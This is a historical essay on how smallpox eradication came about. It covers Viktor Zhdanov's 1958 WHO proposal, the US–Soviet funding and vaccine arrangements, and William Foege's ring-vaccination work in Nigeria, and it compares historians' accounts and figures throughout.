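# Zhdanov, Foege and Smallpox Eradication as a Precedent for Cooperation Between Rival Powers

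## Smallpox and Viktor Zhdanov's proposal at the 1958 World Health Assembly

Smallpox was a contagious, often fatal disease and the first human disease to be eradicated. Its natural transmission ended permanently worldwide, so routine vaccination could stop. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and in 1980 the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, celebrated the end of the disease. Both superpowers took part in the eradication campaign in the middle of the Cold War, so people who worry about newer global dangers, including those from artificial intelligence, cite it as evidence that rival powers can work together.

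Viktor Zhdanov, a virologist and Soviet deputy minister of health, proposed the worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox in 1958. From late 1966, the American epidemiologist William Foege and his colleagues in Nigeria showed that health workers could stop outbreaks by finding cases and vaccinating the people around them. Accounts of the campaign often pair the two men because they shared the 2020 Future of Life Award, given by a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks.

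### The disease and its weak points

The variola virus usually entered the body through the airways. Fever and aches came first, followed within a few days by a rash. The spots filled with pus, scabbed over and left scars on survivors. The most common form killed about a third of its victims within about two weeks, according to the historian Erez Manela, whose article *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010) places the eradication campaign in the history of the Cold War. A milder form, variola minor, killed far fewer.

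Estimates of smallpox deaths in the twentieth century range from 300 million to 500 million, and both are uncertain. Manela, who uses the lower figure, concedes that most of the deaths occurred in places and periods with few reliable data. He argues only that the figure is plausible compared with the influenza of 1918–19, which killed at least 21 million people in under a year. Official case counts are also unreliable. Governments reported 77,555 cases to WHO for 1959, whereas Works in Progress' *The story of Viktor Zhdanov* (2020) puts infections in the 1950s at around 50 million a year, more than six hundred times as many.

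Smallpox was an unusually good candidate for eradication. The virus had no animal host, so it could not persist in wildlife as yellow fever can. Nearly everyone who caught it fell visibly ill, and only the visibly ill passed it on, mostly through close contact. Survivors were immune for life. Vaccination dated back to 1796, when the English physician Edward Jenner found that material from cowpox, a related and much milder infection, protected people against smallpox. By the 1950s several laboratories could freeze-dry smallpox vaccine so that it survived heat and could be taken to places without refrigeration.

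By the middle of the century, Europe and North America had eliminated smallpox through vaccination, but it was still spreading elsewhere. WHO later concluded that smallpox was probably endemic in 59 countries and territories in 1959, meaning that it kept circulating locally rather than only arriving with travellers. These places held 59% of the world's population.

### Brock Chisholm's plan, 1953–1955

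WHO's first Director-General, the Canadian Brock Chisholm, asked the organization for a global campaign in 1953, his last year in office and five years before Zhdanov's proposal. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of WHO's official history by Fenner, Henderson and colleagues (1988), is the fullest account of what followed. Several of the writers had helped to run the later campaign, which is a reason to treat their judgements with more care than the resolutions and accounts they reprint.

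Chisholm wanted a project that would show every member state what WHO was for, and he thought smallpox suited the purpose. He asked the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of member states that governs WHO and sets its budget, for about US$131,000 a year over five years. Delegates from nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan, objected that smallpox was a regional or even local problem and that too little was known. The British delegate called the problem vast and complicated and warned that a campaign might not add to WHO's prestige. The Assembly voted down a French proposal to approve the idea in principle and sent the matter for study.

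The study ended the proposal. Among WHO's regional committees, only the one for the Americas, which had begun its own smallpox programme in 1950, showed any enthusiasm. At the 1954 Assembly some delegates reasonably asked why the disease persisted in countries that had already run large vaccination drives, and nobody had a good answer. Chisholm's successor, Marcolino Candau, then wrote to every member state offering help with smallpox and received two requests for consultants. In 1955 the Assembly merely urged governments to run campaigns "wherever necessary" as part of their ordinary health services.

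Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, a study based on WHO's archives, dispute that this amounted to abandonment, since the Assembly still favoured research and continued vaccination. But the Assembly only encouraged vaccination in general terms and set no worldwide target. It showed that it could set one when it adopted, almost without dissent, a global programme to eradicate malaria, which was costlier and less certain to succeed.

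### Zhdanov's argument

The Soviet Union took no part in any of this. It had withdrawn from WHO in 1948, complaining that Eastern Europe received too little of the organisation's money. WHO's constitution had no provision for leaving, so WHO continued to count it as a member. Soviet delegates returned to active work after 1957, under Nikita Khrushchev's policy of "peaceful coexistence" with the West. At the 1958 Assembly in Minneapolis, Zhdanov tactfully opened his report by quoting Thomas Jefferson, who had written to Jenner in 1806 that future nations would know smallpox only from history.

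By then Zhdanov had been thinking about eradication for some years. In 1951 he took charge of communicable disease control in the Soviet Union and began studying which infections the country might eliminate. He was encouraged by two past successes: the country had ended smallpox transmission in 1936 and Guinea-worm disease in Soviet Central Asia in 1932. Works in Progress credits him with leading both campaigns, but this cannot be right, because he was born in 1914 and would have been about eighteen when the earlier one finished. He concluded from these campaigns that a large effort over a short time could save money in the long run.

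In his report, Zhdanov applied that lesson to the world. The Soviet Union had stopped smallpox at home through compulsory vaccination, across a huge and varied territory. But travellers from Afghanistan and Iran kept bringing it back, and the country recorded 537 cases between 1950 and 1957. (Manela writes of hundreds of imported cases a year, but the recorded total averages about 67.) A country in this position must keep paying to immunize its whole population for as long as the disease survives anywhere else, however successful it is at home. A campaign in the endemic countries, by contrast, eventually ends, so whatever it costs, the annual expense of protection will eventually add up to more.

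The text that the Assembly adopted in 1958 contains a bolder version of the argument: that the world was already spending more on controlling smallpox than it would need to destroy the disease at its sources. Delegates endorsed this claim before seeing WHO's own cost estimate, which came only the following January. Even if the claim was right, much of the saving would go to countries already free of smallpox, while most of the work and expense would fall on the endemic countries, many of them poor. Zhdanov's argument gave the smallpox-free countries a reason to pay for eradication in the endemic ones, but did not oblige them to.

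Zhdanov argued that eradication was feasible because the Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox despite its size, so other countries could too. This argument was weaker, because the Soviet state could compel vaccination and many governments could not. It was also still unclear why smallpox had persisted in some countries despite repeated campaigns, a question raised in 1954. Delegates included that question in the list of topics for WHO to study.

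Zhdanov's report recommended the Leicester system as well as compulsory vaccination with freeze-dried vaccine. The system relied on prompt notification of cases, isolation and quarantine, and was named after the English city that had used it in response to popular resistance to compulsory vaccination. Fenner and colleagues read the passage as proposing a way to speed up the campaign, while Manela reads it as proposing a fallback where compulsion would not work. The system was a forerunner of the method that Foege's team later used in Nigeria. The Soviet delegation left the Leicester system out of the draft resolution, and no one restored it.

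Zhdanov wrote in his report that complete eradication was possible within ten years, but the resolution he proposed allowed only four or five. Vaccine production and training would start in 1958, the main endemic populations would be vaccinated in 1959 and 1960, and a second round would follow in 1961 and 1962 wherever the disease survived.

### Two resolutions

The World Health Assembly made two rather different decisions about smallpox in 1958 and 1959, and popular accounts tend to merge them. Works in Progress says the 1958 Assembly voted unanimously for a global campaign, while Origins, a history site at Ohio State University, dates the proposal to 1959.

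Bhattacharya and Campani found that Soviet officials showed a first draft of the proposal to supporters inside WHO on 6 March 1958. The draft called for a special smallpox section at headquarters, but the final version, which the Soviet delegation submitted on 6 June, did not. In the committee debate on 11 and 12 June, delegates from Ecuador and the Netherlands argued that smallpox mattered as much as malaria and might be easier to eradicate. The Australian and Swiss delegates wanted the Assembly to wait until the endemic countries had committed the necessary resources. Amendments from Ireland and New Zealand then turned the plan into an inquiry.

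The final resolution, WHA11.54, instructed the Director-General to study the financial, administrative and technical implications of eradication and report back. It kept the Soviet timetable, but only as a recommendation to governments.

It is not entirely clear how delegates adopted the 1958 proposal. Bhattacharya and Campani write that the committee accepted the proposals unanimously, and elsewhere in the same article that the resolution passed by a majority vote. Both can be true, since a unanimous vote is also a majority, but neither they nor Fenner and colleagues give a count for the full Assembly. It is safest to say that delegates broadly agreed to a study in 1958, and that the committee did so unanimously. Fenner and colleagues record that in 1959 delegates voted unanimously for WHA12.54, the resolution that committed WHO to eradication. Even the one doubter, a South African who could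 not say whether the goal was practical without knowing the position in other countries, supported it.

Candau's study lay between the two votes. It rested on a questionnaire to governments (the histories disagree on whether twenty or fifty replied) and on the belief that smallpox would die out wherever a country successfully vaccinated 80% of its people within four or five years. This is mass vaccination, in which teams aim for a fixed share of the population wherever the cases happen to be. Candau counted about 977 million people in endemic areas and allowed ten cents for each:

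977 million × US$0.10 ≈ US$97.7 million

The estimate was rough in both directions. It priced the vaccination of everybody, though the plan required only four people in five, which would have cost about $78 million. It also left out China, then not a member of WHO, whose 657 million people would have added nearly $66 million at the same rate. Set beside WHO's plans for 1960, region by region, Fenner and colleagues' figures look like this:

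| WHO region | Estimated cost of vaccination (US$) | WHO smallpox budget, 1960 (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| South-East Asia | 54,148,400 | 14,286 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 16,305,900 | 46,236 |
| Africa | 12,810,200 | 0 |
| Americas | 10,522,900 | 91,718 |
| Western Pacific | 3,955,500 | 0 |
| Interregional | – | 38,400 |
| Total | 97,742,900 | 190,640 |

Under Candau's plan, national governments would run the campaigns and pay most of the cost, while WHO would provide advice, training and one full-time medical officer at headquarters. The estimate came to about $19.5 million a year over five years, more than WHO's entire regular budget in 1959, and Candau warned that governments would have to spend appreciably more than they had set aside. Africa and South-East Asia were to receive a total of $14,286, although the delegates named them as the most important remaining sources of infection.

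Nobody in the 1959 debate remarked on the gap between the need and the budget, or asked for voluntary contributions to close it. Resolution WHA12.54 refers to urgency and tells the Director-General to provide for smallpox in future budgets, but it specifies no amount. It also omits the 1958 timetable and replaces that year's boldest economic claim, that vaccination might become redundant, with a promise that countries could vaccinate less often.

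Delegates had rejected Chisholm's plan at $131,000 a year, and they now unanimously accepted Zhdanov's with a budget of about the same size. They had changed their minds about the goal, which gave the Soviet delegation a promise to hold WHO to in later years. But they had not yet agreed to pay for eradication, and this made unanimity easy to reach.

### The Soviet vaccine

The Soviet Union offered 25 million doses of freeze-dried vaccine at Minneapolis. Manela calls this an annual donation and cites the resolution with which WHO's Executive Board accepted it, but the accounts that Fenner and colleagues reprint suggest a single gift. WHO's special account for smallpox shows one Soviet contribution, valued at $285,000, in 1958, and no others through 1966. By the end of 1963, Soviet vaccine donations to that account still totalled 25 million doses, whereas annual donations of that size from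 1958 onward would have totalled well over 100 million.

The Soviet Union also gave large quantities of vaccine directly to India and other countries, outside WHO's accounts. Manela may have conflated these donations with the gift to WHO. When the Board accepted that gift, it added a condition drafted by Milton Siegel, an Assistant Director-General of WHO, that WHO make sure any donated vaccine was of acceptable quality. This condition proved important later, as no international standard existed at the time.

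### Motives

Fenner and colleagues trace the initiative to Zhdanov himself, and his work from 1951 onwards supports this. Manela sees the proposal as a Soviet attempt to take the lead in a field that the United States dominated through the malaria programme, which it largely funded and Moscow distrusted. The two explanations are compatible, since an official may get the chance to pursue a long-held idea when it becomes useful to his government.

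The other delegates' reasons for supporting the proposal are harder to establish. The historian Nancy Stepan has attributed their support to a wish to welcome the Soviet Union back. Bhattacharya and Campani find that too simple, and point to the months of preparation and to the severe outbreaks of 1957 and 1958, which delegates from Ecuador and Vietnam raised in the debate. The minutes show what delegates were willing to argue in public, but they are poor evidence of whether courtesy or calculation influenced them. Nor can they explain why the American delegation did not speak when the Assembly discussed smallpox in 1959. In the year of the unanimous vote, WHO spent about $64,000 on smallpox and more than $13 million on malaria.

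## How the United States and the Soviet Union came to cooperate

Smallpox received only 0.6% of WHO's funds from 1960 to 1966, according to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*. At first, one medical officer and a secretary ran the global programme from Geneva, while WHO headquarters had five professionals working on leprosy and 28 on malaria. Soviet delegates complained about this every year, and American delegates slowly came to agree. When the World Health Assembly finally approved substantial funding for smallpox in 1966, both delegations had argued for less.

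### The slow years, 1959–1966

Manela writes that Soviet officials distrusted the malaria programme, with some justification, as a bid to extend American influence in poorer countries. He attributes the American silence on smallpox in 1958 and 1959 to the same rivalry. In his account, American officials thought that if Soviet officials wanted to show enthusiasm for international health, they could join the malaria programme. His evidence is a briefing paper that an interdepartmental committee in Washington wrote in September 1959, before Khrushchev's visit. But the lines he quotes are about malaria, and the committee wrote them four months after the smallpox vote. They show what American officials wanted from the Soviet Union, though the reason American delegates kept quiet about smallpox can only be inferred from them.

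Candau, still Director-General, had his own reasons for holding back smallpox eradication. He had worked in Brazil and thought it impossible to vaccinate 80% of the people in the Amazon, and in 1964 a WHO expert committee raised the target to the whole population. The malaria programme was already in trouble, and a second failure could have ruined WHO's credibility. His caution made sense if eradication needed such high coverage, though fieldwork later showed that it did not.

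Soviet delegates grew blunter. In 1962 one of them regretted that WHO had not taken up Soviet offers of specialists. P. M. Kaul, a WHO Assistant Director-General, replied that countries were short of vaccinators and organisation, not experts. In 1965 another Soviet delegate called malaria WHO's "favourite daughter" and smallpox its "foster child".

The American position began to shift before 1965, the date most accounts give. At the 1963 Assembly, the American delegate C. L. Williams called the $227,100 planned for the following year inadequate and argued that WHO should pay for smallpox from its regular budget, to which every member contributes. By then, India's national campaign was receiving American aid in local currency and about 100 million doses of Soviet vaccine a year. In 1964, before any president had announced a policy, the United States and the Soviet Union joined Australia, Chile,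 India and Liberia in sponsoring a resolution that demanded a full plan.

Smallpox was also declining faster than anyone in Geneva realised. Fenner and colleagues later worked out that the number of endemic countries and territories fell from 59 in 1959 to 31 at the start of 1967, and that those 31 held 31% of the world's population. WHO's programme accounts for only part of this decline, since nine of the 59 were already close to stopping transmission in 1959. The largest of the nine was China, which ended smallpox in about 1961 while outside WHO. A WHO team did not obtain the data to confirm this until 1978.

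### Johnson's commitment

By the early 1960s many mosquito populations had become resistant to DDT, the insecticide the malaria programme depended on, and American health officials were looking for a better target. In 1962 James Watt, who ran the international office of the US Public Health Service, asked fellow members of the American Public Health Association which disease the country should help to eradicate. Several chose smallpox. One told him it would be good to prove "just once" that people could eradicate a disease deliberately.

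These officials got their political opening in 1965. The United Nations had declared an International Cooperation Year to mark its twentieth anniversary, and WHO had chosen smallpox as the theme of World Health Day in April. Fenner and colleagues write that a proposed presidential message for the day came to nothing, but Manela writes that the White House released one. Manela is more likely to be right, because he worked from President Lyndon Johnson's papers. Both agree that Johnson issued a statement on 18 May, timed for the World Health Assembly. In it he said that the United States was ready to work with other countries to end smallpox by 1975, but he promised no particular sum.

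Manela argues that the war in Vietnam was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries, and that smallpox offered Johnson a cheap and uncontroversial way to show goodwill. The papers he cites firmly establish the link with International Cooperation Year. The link with Vietnam is plausible, but he cites no document for it, so it remains his inference. At home, the administration could also present this cooperation as part of its rivalry with the Soviet Union. Manela found a speech in which an administration official told Americans that health aid was a weapon against communism, which bred in "disease and poverty".

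Johnson's pledge became a programme through an existing plan to vaccinate against measles in Africa. American researchers had tested a new measles vaccine in Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) in 1961, and by 1965 the US Agency for International Development had agreed to support measles vaccination in eleven African countries. It asked the federal Communicable Disease Center (CDC) in Atlanta for technical help. D. A. Henderson, an epidemiologist there, thought the plan made little sense because the countries could not afford to continue vaccinating once the aid stopped, whereas eradicating smallpox from the region might do permanent good. Two months after Johnson's statement, the CDC proposed a much larger campaign against both diseases, and in November the White House announced plans to protect 105 million people in 18 countries.

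Fenner and colleagues, including Henderson, describe the American commitment as a "reluctantly accepted by-product" of the measles campaign. This fits the sequence of events better than a major change of strategy does. But Johnson had already promised support publicly, which presumably made the CDC's expensive proposal harder to refuse.

### The 1966 budget vote

At the 1965 Assembly the United States still opposed paying for smallpox eradication from WHO's regular budget. Its policy was that WHO should give advice and voluntary donations should cover equipment and supplies. Williams, who had argued for the regular budget two years earlier, introduced a resolution asking the Director-General to look for money again.

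Candau had looked for funding before, with little success. For 1967 he proposed an ordinary budget and a separate $2.4 million for smallpox that the Assembly could accept or refuse. Manela thinks this was a bargaining move, and that Candau expected rich countries to object and was willing to give up the smallpox money. Bhattacharya and Campani point out that two officials who worked under Candau remembered him differently. Henderson later said the Director-General had tried to derail the programme, while Isao Arita, the Japanese physician who succeeded Henderson as its head, recalled Candau defending eradication before WHO's Executive Board in January 1966.

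The sums were small for the countries that objected to them. The full smallpox allocation would have added $801,660 to the American contribution, while the United States estimated that routine smallpox vaccination at home cost it $20 million a year. Even so, the American delegation proposed a smaller allocation of about $1.4 million. France proposed about $1 million, and the Soviet Union backed France. Nineteen developing countries, along with Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, spoke in favor of Candau's full figure.

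A WHO budget needed a two-thirds majority. The French proposal lost by 66 votes to 18 and the American one by 54 to 36. Candau's proposal then passed by 60 to 26, with 12 abstentions. That was two votes more than it needed, and the narrowest margin for any WHO budget until then.

The Soviet delegation supported the smallest budget on offer, which is odd because it had spent years demanding a real programme. Fenner and colleagues explain that most industrialised countries opposed large increases in United Nations agencies' budgets on principle, and that some governments had trouble finding convertible currency for their contributions. Either could account for the Soviet position. The Soviet Union could supply vaccine made at home without spending dollars, and after the budget passed, its delegate Dmitry Venediktov promised 25 million doses a year for three years. The American delegation described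 its plans for West Africa.

Both governments therefore gave generously on their own terms but resisted a larger common budget. The Intensified Programme, which began in January 1967, got its core funding only because poorer countries outvoted them. Even then, it received only $2.4 million for work in 41 countries, or less than $60,000 each.

### The working arrangements

WHO officials wanted an American to run the programme, partly so that the United States would share the blame if it failed, and they asked for Henderson. He later claimed he had accepted under duress, though Manela cites evidence that he wanted the post and manoeuvred for it. Soviet officials objected that eradication had been their initiative and that a Russian should lead it.

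The objection did not last. In a 1998 article, Henderson recalled going nervously to Venediktov in May 1967 to ask for continued vaccine donations. Venediktov told him that Soviet officials had checked him out, considered him honest and would support him fully, though he could guarantee vaccine only a year at a time. That limit is hard to reconcile with the three-year promise Venediktov had made in public a year earlier. The two men may have been discussing other donations, or Henderson may have misremembered.

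Soviet and American staff worked together in Geneva. *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980*, the next chapter of WHO's official history, lists a succession of Soviet medical officers and an American administrator in Henderson's unit, which usually had only ten people. Countries sent specimens from suspected patients to Geneva, where a secretary repacked them and sent them out once a week, alternating between laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow so that neither was overloaded.

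Vaccine quality was a more delicate matter. When WHO surveyed producers in 1967, much of the vaccine from developing countries and some from industrialised ones failed to meet international standards. Henderson's staff extended the quality condition on the first Soviet gift to all vaccine used in WHO-supported campaigns, including vaccine that governments gave each other directly. The Soviet vaccine had problems too. In a confidential memorandum of October 1968, Henderson told colleagues to settle such problems "quietly and effectively" and not to discuss them openly. The memorandum was written at the time, so it is better evidence than his later recollections, and it suggests that maintaining good relations took considerable effort.

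WHO could not compel governments to act, so Henderson relied on the influence of the two powers. He briefed both delegations before each Assembly so that they would keep smallpox on the agenda, which let him embarrass countries that were making little progress. He also asked American and Soviet diplomats in endemic countries to press health officials who were slow to cooperate. Manela's account does not show how often this worked, but an official who resisted could not easily seek one power's support against the other.

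### Money and vaccine

Historians often summarise the arrangement as American money and Soviet vaccine, which is roughly right but leaves out a good deal. International aid to the programme totalled about $98 million from 1967 to 1979, including $34 million from WHO's regular budget. The United States paid nearly a third of that budget in 1967. Outside that budget, *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* credits the United States with $25.0 million, Sweden with $15.7 million and the Soviet Union with $8.8 million. Of the American sum, $17.4 million was direct aid to countries, although Manela describes the sum as payments into the programme's account. Sweden supplied nearly half the cash in WHO's special account for smallpox, most of it after 1973, when the campaigns in India and Bangladesh were short of funds.

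The Soviet figure looks low partly because of how donors priced vaccine. The recorded values of Soviet gifts through WHO work out at no more than about $14.50 per thousand doses, while production in industrialised countries cost $30 to $40. At those costs, the Soviet contribution would be worth at least twice as much.

Totals for Soviet vaccine range from 450 million to 1.5 billion doses in circulation today, and Manela's is higher still. The main figures count different things:

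| Doses | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| More than 1,400 million | Soviet gifts made directly to other countries, 1958–1979 |
| More than 298 million | Soviet gifts through WHO's special account, 1967–1984 |
| Nearly 1,700 million | Manela's sum of these two figures |
| 465 million | Gifts from all countries through WHO's special account, 1967–1984 |
| More than 190 million | American gifts made directly, mostly to West and Central Africa |

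The best estimate of total Soviet donations is about 1.7 billion doses. This assumes, as Manela does, that the first figure covers only direct gifts. The wording in WHO's history supports this reading but does not quite settle it. If the figure also includes gifts through WHO, the total is nearer 1.4 billion. A total of 1.5 billion may be a loose rounding of the same number. The figure of 450 million is far too low for all Soviet donations, and may be a garbled version of the 465 million that all countries gave through WHO.

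The Soviet Union supplied more than four-fifths of the donated vaccine, but a smaller share of all the vaccine used. Manela claims that it provided nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses used in the campaign, but two billion is about the total of the donations in the table. That total leaves out vaccine that endemic countries made for themselves, and by 1971 laboratories in the endemic regions were producing about 250 million doses a year.

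Much of the Soviet vaccine also arrived before the cooperation began. WHO's history values direct Soviet gifts from 1967 to 1979 at $5.3 million. At the usual price of $10 to $16 per thousand doses, that would be roughly 330 to 530 million doses, leaving well over half of the 1,400 million for the years before 1967. This rough calculation suggests that the Soviet Union was giving vaccine on a very large scale before it had American support.

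### Manela's reading and its critics

Manela calls the smallpox campaign arguably the most successful superpower collaboration of the Cold War, and argues that competition produced it. Each government became interested in smallpox because it wanted influence in the developing world. Once the leaders had approved the campaign, they paid it little attention, which left officials such as Henderson and Venediktov free to work together. WHO could take the credit, which neither government would have given the other.

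The spending figures support him for the early years. From 1967 to 1970 more than half of all international spending on the programme was direct aid, mainly American support in West and Central Africa and Soviet vaccine for Asia. But competition also helps to explain the delay. If the American delegation held back in 1959 because smallpox was a Soviet cause, as Manela believes, then the rivalry that led to the proposal also helped to keep the programme short of money for years.

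Bhattacharya and Campani object to histories that begin in the mid-1960s and focus on the Cold War. They consider Manela more careful than most, but think such accounts neglect WHO's regional offices and the governments that did the work. India, for example, ran pilot projects in 1960 and 1961 and began a national campaign in 1962. Brazil's military government, which took power in 1964, adopted smallpox eradication partly to win international recognition. It then allowed WHO's regional office only three medical officers and a statistician in the campaign. Argentina joined the Intensified Programme in 1967 after insisting on using its own, cheaper liquid vaccine.

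These cases are good evidence that neither WHO nor the superpowers could dictate terms. The fall from 59 endemic countries to 31 and the 1966 vote also support this. Bhattacharya and Campani argue less convincingly that the results of 1958–1966 persuaded governments to expand the programme. Delegates to the 1965 Assembly knew of some successes, because Candau told them that about twelve countries had eradicated smallpox since 1959, but they mostly complained about slow progress. WHO also could not yet confirm the greatest success, China's.

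Their account is the better guide to who ended transmission in each country and who voted for the funding. Manela better explains where much of the outside help came from and why two governments with competing health programmes came to support the same one.

### What the cooperation did not cover

While the Soviet Union was helping to eradicate smallpox, it was also secretly developing the virus as a weapon. Manela treats this as established in a single sentence, relying on a history of smallpox by Jonathan Tucker and a memoir by Ken Alibek, who is billed as the man who ran the Soviet biological weapons programme. Alibek was well placed to know, but his memoir is one participant's account, and Manela cites no Soviet document that would settle the programme's scale or dates.

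Some accounts also place Zhdanov on the council that directed the weapons programme. If they are right, the man who proposed eradicating smallpox later helped oversee a programme that was turning it into a weapon, though membership alone would not show what he knew about the smallpox work. Neither Manela nor WHO's history mentions such a role. WHO's history was published in 1988, when the programme was still secret, so the omission there means little, but the claim still needs evidence from other sources.

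The cooperation included no way to uncover any of this. WHO could test Soviet vaccine and reject a bad batch, and it routinely sent specimens from patients with suspected smallpox to a Moscow laboratory. Neither history reports that those specimens reached weapons scientists, but neither describes any way for outsiders to check what Soviet laboratories did with the virus.

Secrecy and limited sources both make Soviet conduct hard to judge. Manela worked mainly in American and WHO archives, and his Soviet sources are published works. Bhattacharya and Campani also relied largely on WHO's papers. The friendliest account of relations with Moscow comes from Henderson, who wrote it decades later and had reason to be proud of the result. Manela suspects it makes the relationship sound smoother than it was. American motives are therefore much better documented than Soviet ones. None of these historians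 cites an internal Soviet record that explains why Moscow accepted Henderson or why it backed the smaller budget in 1966.

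## Ring vaccination and the evidence from outbreaks

The United States and the Soviet Union supplied vaccine for mass vaccination, which required a level of coverage that Candau thought some countries could not reach. In ring vaccination, health workers instead looked for people with smallpox and vaccinated those around them, which could end an outbreak even when most of the population was unvaccinated.

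### How the method works

Health workers first have to find the cases. Official reports in Nigeria covered only about 5% of them, according to *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox* (Lane, 2006). Michael Lane, who helped run the CDC's programme in West Africa, describes how its teams showed pictures of smallpox patients at markets and schools and asked whether anyone had seen a similar rash at home. They isolated patients in their own houses, because families hid sick relatives to keep them out of smallpox hospitals, where care was poor and many died. The teams then traced and vaccinated everyone who had been close to a patient, sometimes staying overnight to catch people returning from distant fields. They or local helpers watched these contacts for fever. Finally, they vaccinated the contacts' own contacts, often the whole village, in case a vaccination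 had failed or they had missed someone. Foege's team in Nigeria also vaccinated places that the disease seemed likely to reach next.

Health workers had time to do all this because smallpox spread slowly. The virus multiplied for about two weeks before the first symptoms, Foege writes in *House on Fire* (2011), his memoir of the campaign, and vaccination within about three days of exposure could still prevent the disease. Patients became infectious only three or four days after their fever began, when most were too ill to travel. In West Africa one patient rarely infected as many as three others, and most of those infected lived in the same household. Measles was much harder to contain because one case often led to six or more others, and people caught it in markets and schools, where nobody could trace who had infected whom.

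A simple example shows how thorough the tracing has to be. Suppose that each patient would infect five people if nobody were immune. An outbreak shrinks if each patient infects fewer than one person on average:

new infections per case = 5 × (1 − vaccine efficacy × share of people reached in time)

| Strategy | Share reached | Vaccine efficacy | New infections per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass vaccination | 80% of everyone | 100% | 1.0 |
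| Mass vaccination | 80% of everyone | 95% | 1.2 |
| Ring vaccination | 85% of contacts | 95% | 0.96 |
| Ring vaccination | 70% of contacts | 95% | 1.7 |
| Ring vaccination, half the population already immune | 70% of contacts | 95% | 0.84 |

At 95% vaccine efficacy, either mass or ring vaccination has to reach about 84% of its target group to stop an outbreak. The target group for mass vaccination is the whole population, while for ring vaccination it is the contacts of current patients, who may number only a few hundred. But a ring vaccination team has to reach those contacts within days, and it misses the contacts of patients it hasn't found. A team that finds 90% of patients and vaccinates 90% of their contacts reaches only 81% of all contacts, and the outbreak keeps growing slowly. If half the population is already immune, the task is much easier, and a team that would otherwise have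 failed can succeed.

### The Ogoja outbreak

Foege was a missionary doctor and CDC consultant in Nigeria when he began using the method. He had joined the CDC's Epidemic Intelligence Service, which trains disease investigators, in 1962, and later left to study public health at Harvard. In 1965 he went to a church medical centre in Ogoja province, in Nigeria's Eastern Region, and a year later the CDC hired him to advise its smallpox programme. He was no longer an Epidemic Intelligence Service officer by then, although Emory University's *The smallpox chronicles* describes him as one.

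Foege did not arrive with a new strategy. *CDC and the Smallpox Crusade*, the agency's own history, quotes him writing in 1965 that there was "no substitute for adequate vaccination" and that Nigeria should consider a mass campaign.

Harden and Foege's interview *Dr. William Foege* (2006) gives the fullest first-hand account of what changed Foege's mind. On 4 December 1966 a missionary, Hector Ottemüller, radioed him about a possible outbreak several miles from the nearest road. Foege confirmed that it was smallpox. The programme had barely started, he had little vaccine, and he learned that no more was coming.

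The missionaries in the area spoke to each other by radio every evening. Foege used that night's call to give each of them an area to search, and they sent runners to every village. By the following night he knew which villages had smallpox, and his team used most of its vaccine there. It used the rest in three places where he expected the disease to spread next, based on markets and family ties. People in two of those places were already incubating smallpox, but the team had vaccinated there before the first patients fell ill. The outbreak ended within three or four weeks.

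*Western and Central Africa*, a chapter of WHO's official history, broadly agrees. It records one outbreak of 19 cases that ended in four weeks and two others, of 14 and five cases, that ended within three weeks. Lane dates these events to early 1967, but both of the more detailed accounts give December 1966. The Lasker Foundation's *William Foege* says that the team stopped the outbreak in two weeks by vaccinating 7–8% of the population. The other accounts contradict the two-week figure, and none gives a percentage for Ogoja. Lasker's percentage may derive from the one for the whole Eastern Region, where teams had vaccinated 750,000 of 12 million people, about 6%, by the end of June 1967.

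The outbreaks might have ended without intervention. Foege's team found that the last recorded epidemic in the area had been in 1950, although few people living away from the roads had been vaccinated since. Older records also suggested that smallpox usually entered the region from the north and did not persist in most of it. But the disease had already been spreading slowly southwards for five months when the team arrived, so the team probably deserves credit for ending it within a month.

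The Eastern Region's health ministry then agreed to focus on finding and containing outbreaks. Foege told Harden that this cleared the region of smallpox in five months, but the campaign was larger and messier than that suggests. *Faith Tabernacle Smallpox Epidemic* (Thompson and Foege, 1968) mentions an epidemic around the town of Effium with 754 cases and 180 deaths between December 1966 and May 1967. The Eastern Region is good evidence that a country did not need to vaccinate 80% of its people to stop smallpox, but the teams combined ring vaccination with local mass campaigns that covered whole towns in the affected areas, including the regional capital, Enugu.

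The region had declared independence as Biafra in May, and war began in July while Foege was at a meeting in Ghana. He could not return to check on the last known outbreak. Health workers in Biafra later sent specimens from suspected cases to laboratories abroad, which found no smallpox virus in any of them.

### An outbreak in a vaccinated town

In February 1967 the programme ran a mass campaign in the eastern town of Abakaliki and successfully vaccinated at least 88.5% of the population. On 2 April two unvaccinated children arrived from Effium, one of them already feverish. By 20 June there had been 32 cases in the town, 30 of them among members of the Faith Tabernacle, a church of about 120 people who refused all medical care, including vaccination.

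Because the church hid its patients until late May, Thompson and Foege could see how smallpox spread when nobody intervened. The first patients lived in a compound of six families, all church members. The disease took seven weeks to reach every family, but it infected 12 of the 14 susceptible people exposed there. Smallpox spread slowly enough for a team to catch up with it, but it was unlikely to stop by itself among unvaccinated people living together.

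Thompson and Foege concluded that no level of coverage was high enough if it left such groups unprotected. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a review of lessons for malaria, gives a much larger example from Central Java. A 1969 survey there found that more than 95% of 23 million people had been vaccinated, yet the province recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among people the vaccinators had missed.

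Abakaliki is also evidence for mass vaccination, because the campaign had protected nearly everyone who accepted it. The affected compounds housed 177 people who did not belong to the church. Most of them were vaccinated, and only two of the 177 caught smallpox.

In his interview almost forty years later, Foege dated the Abakaliki campaign to late 1966 and described it as one of two experiences that led his team to change strategy. But health workers discovered the outbreak only in late May 1967, months after the region had changed its approach. The campaign therefore cannot have prompted the original decision, though it may have helped to persuade other countries.

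### West and Central Africa, 1967–1970

The American-funded programme covered 20 countries, and most of them began with mass vaccination. In June 1968 Foege, now working for the CDC in Atlanta, proposed that the countries where smallpox remained give priority to finding and containing outbreaks. The CDC, then called the National Communicable Disease Center, explained its reasoning in *The SEP Report* (1969). Between 1960 and 1967, for every case reported in September, 27 more were reported over the next eleven months, compared with five for every case in April. Stopping an outbreak in September, when smallpox was at its seasonal low, could therefore prevent about five times as many cases as stopping one in April.

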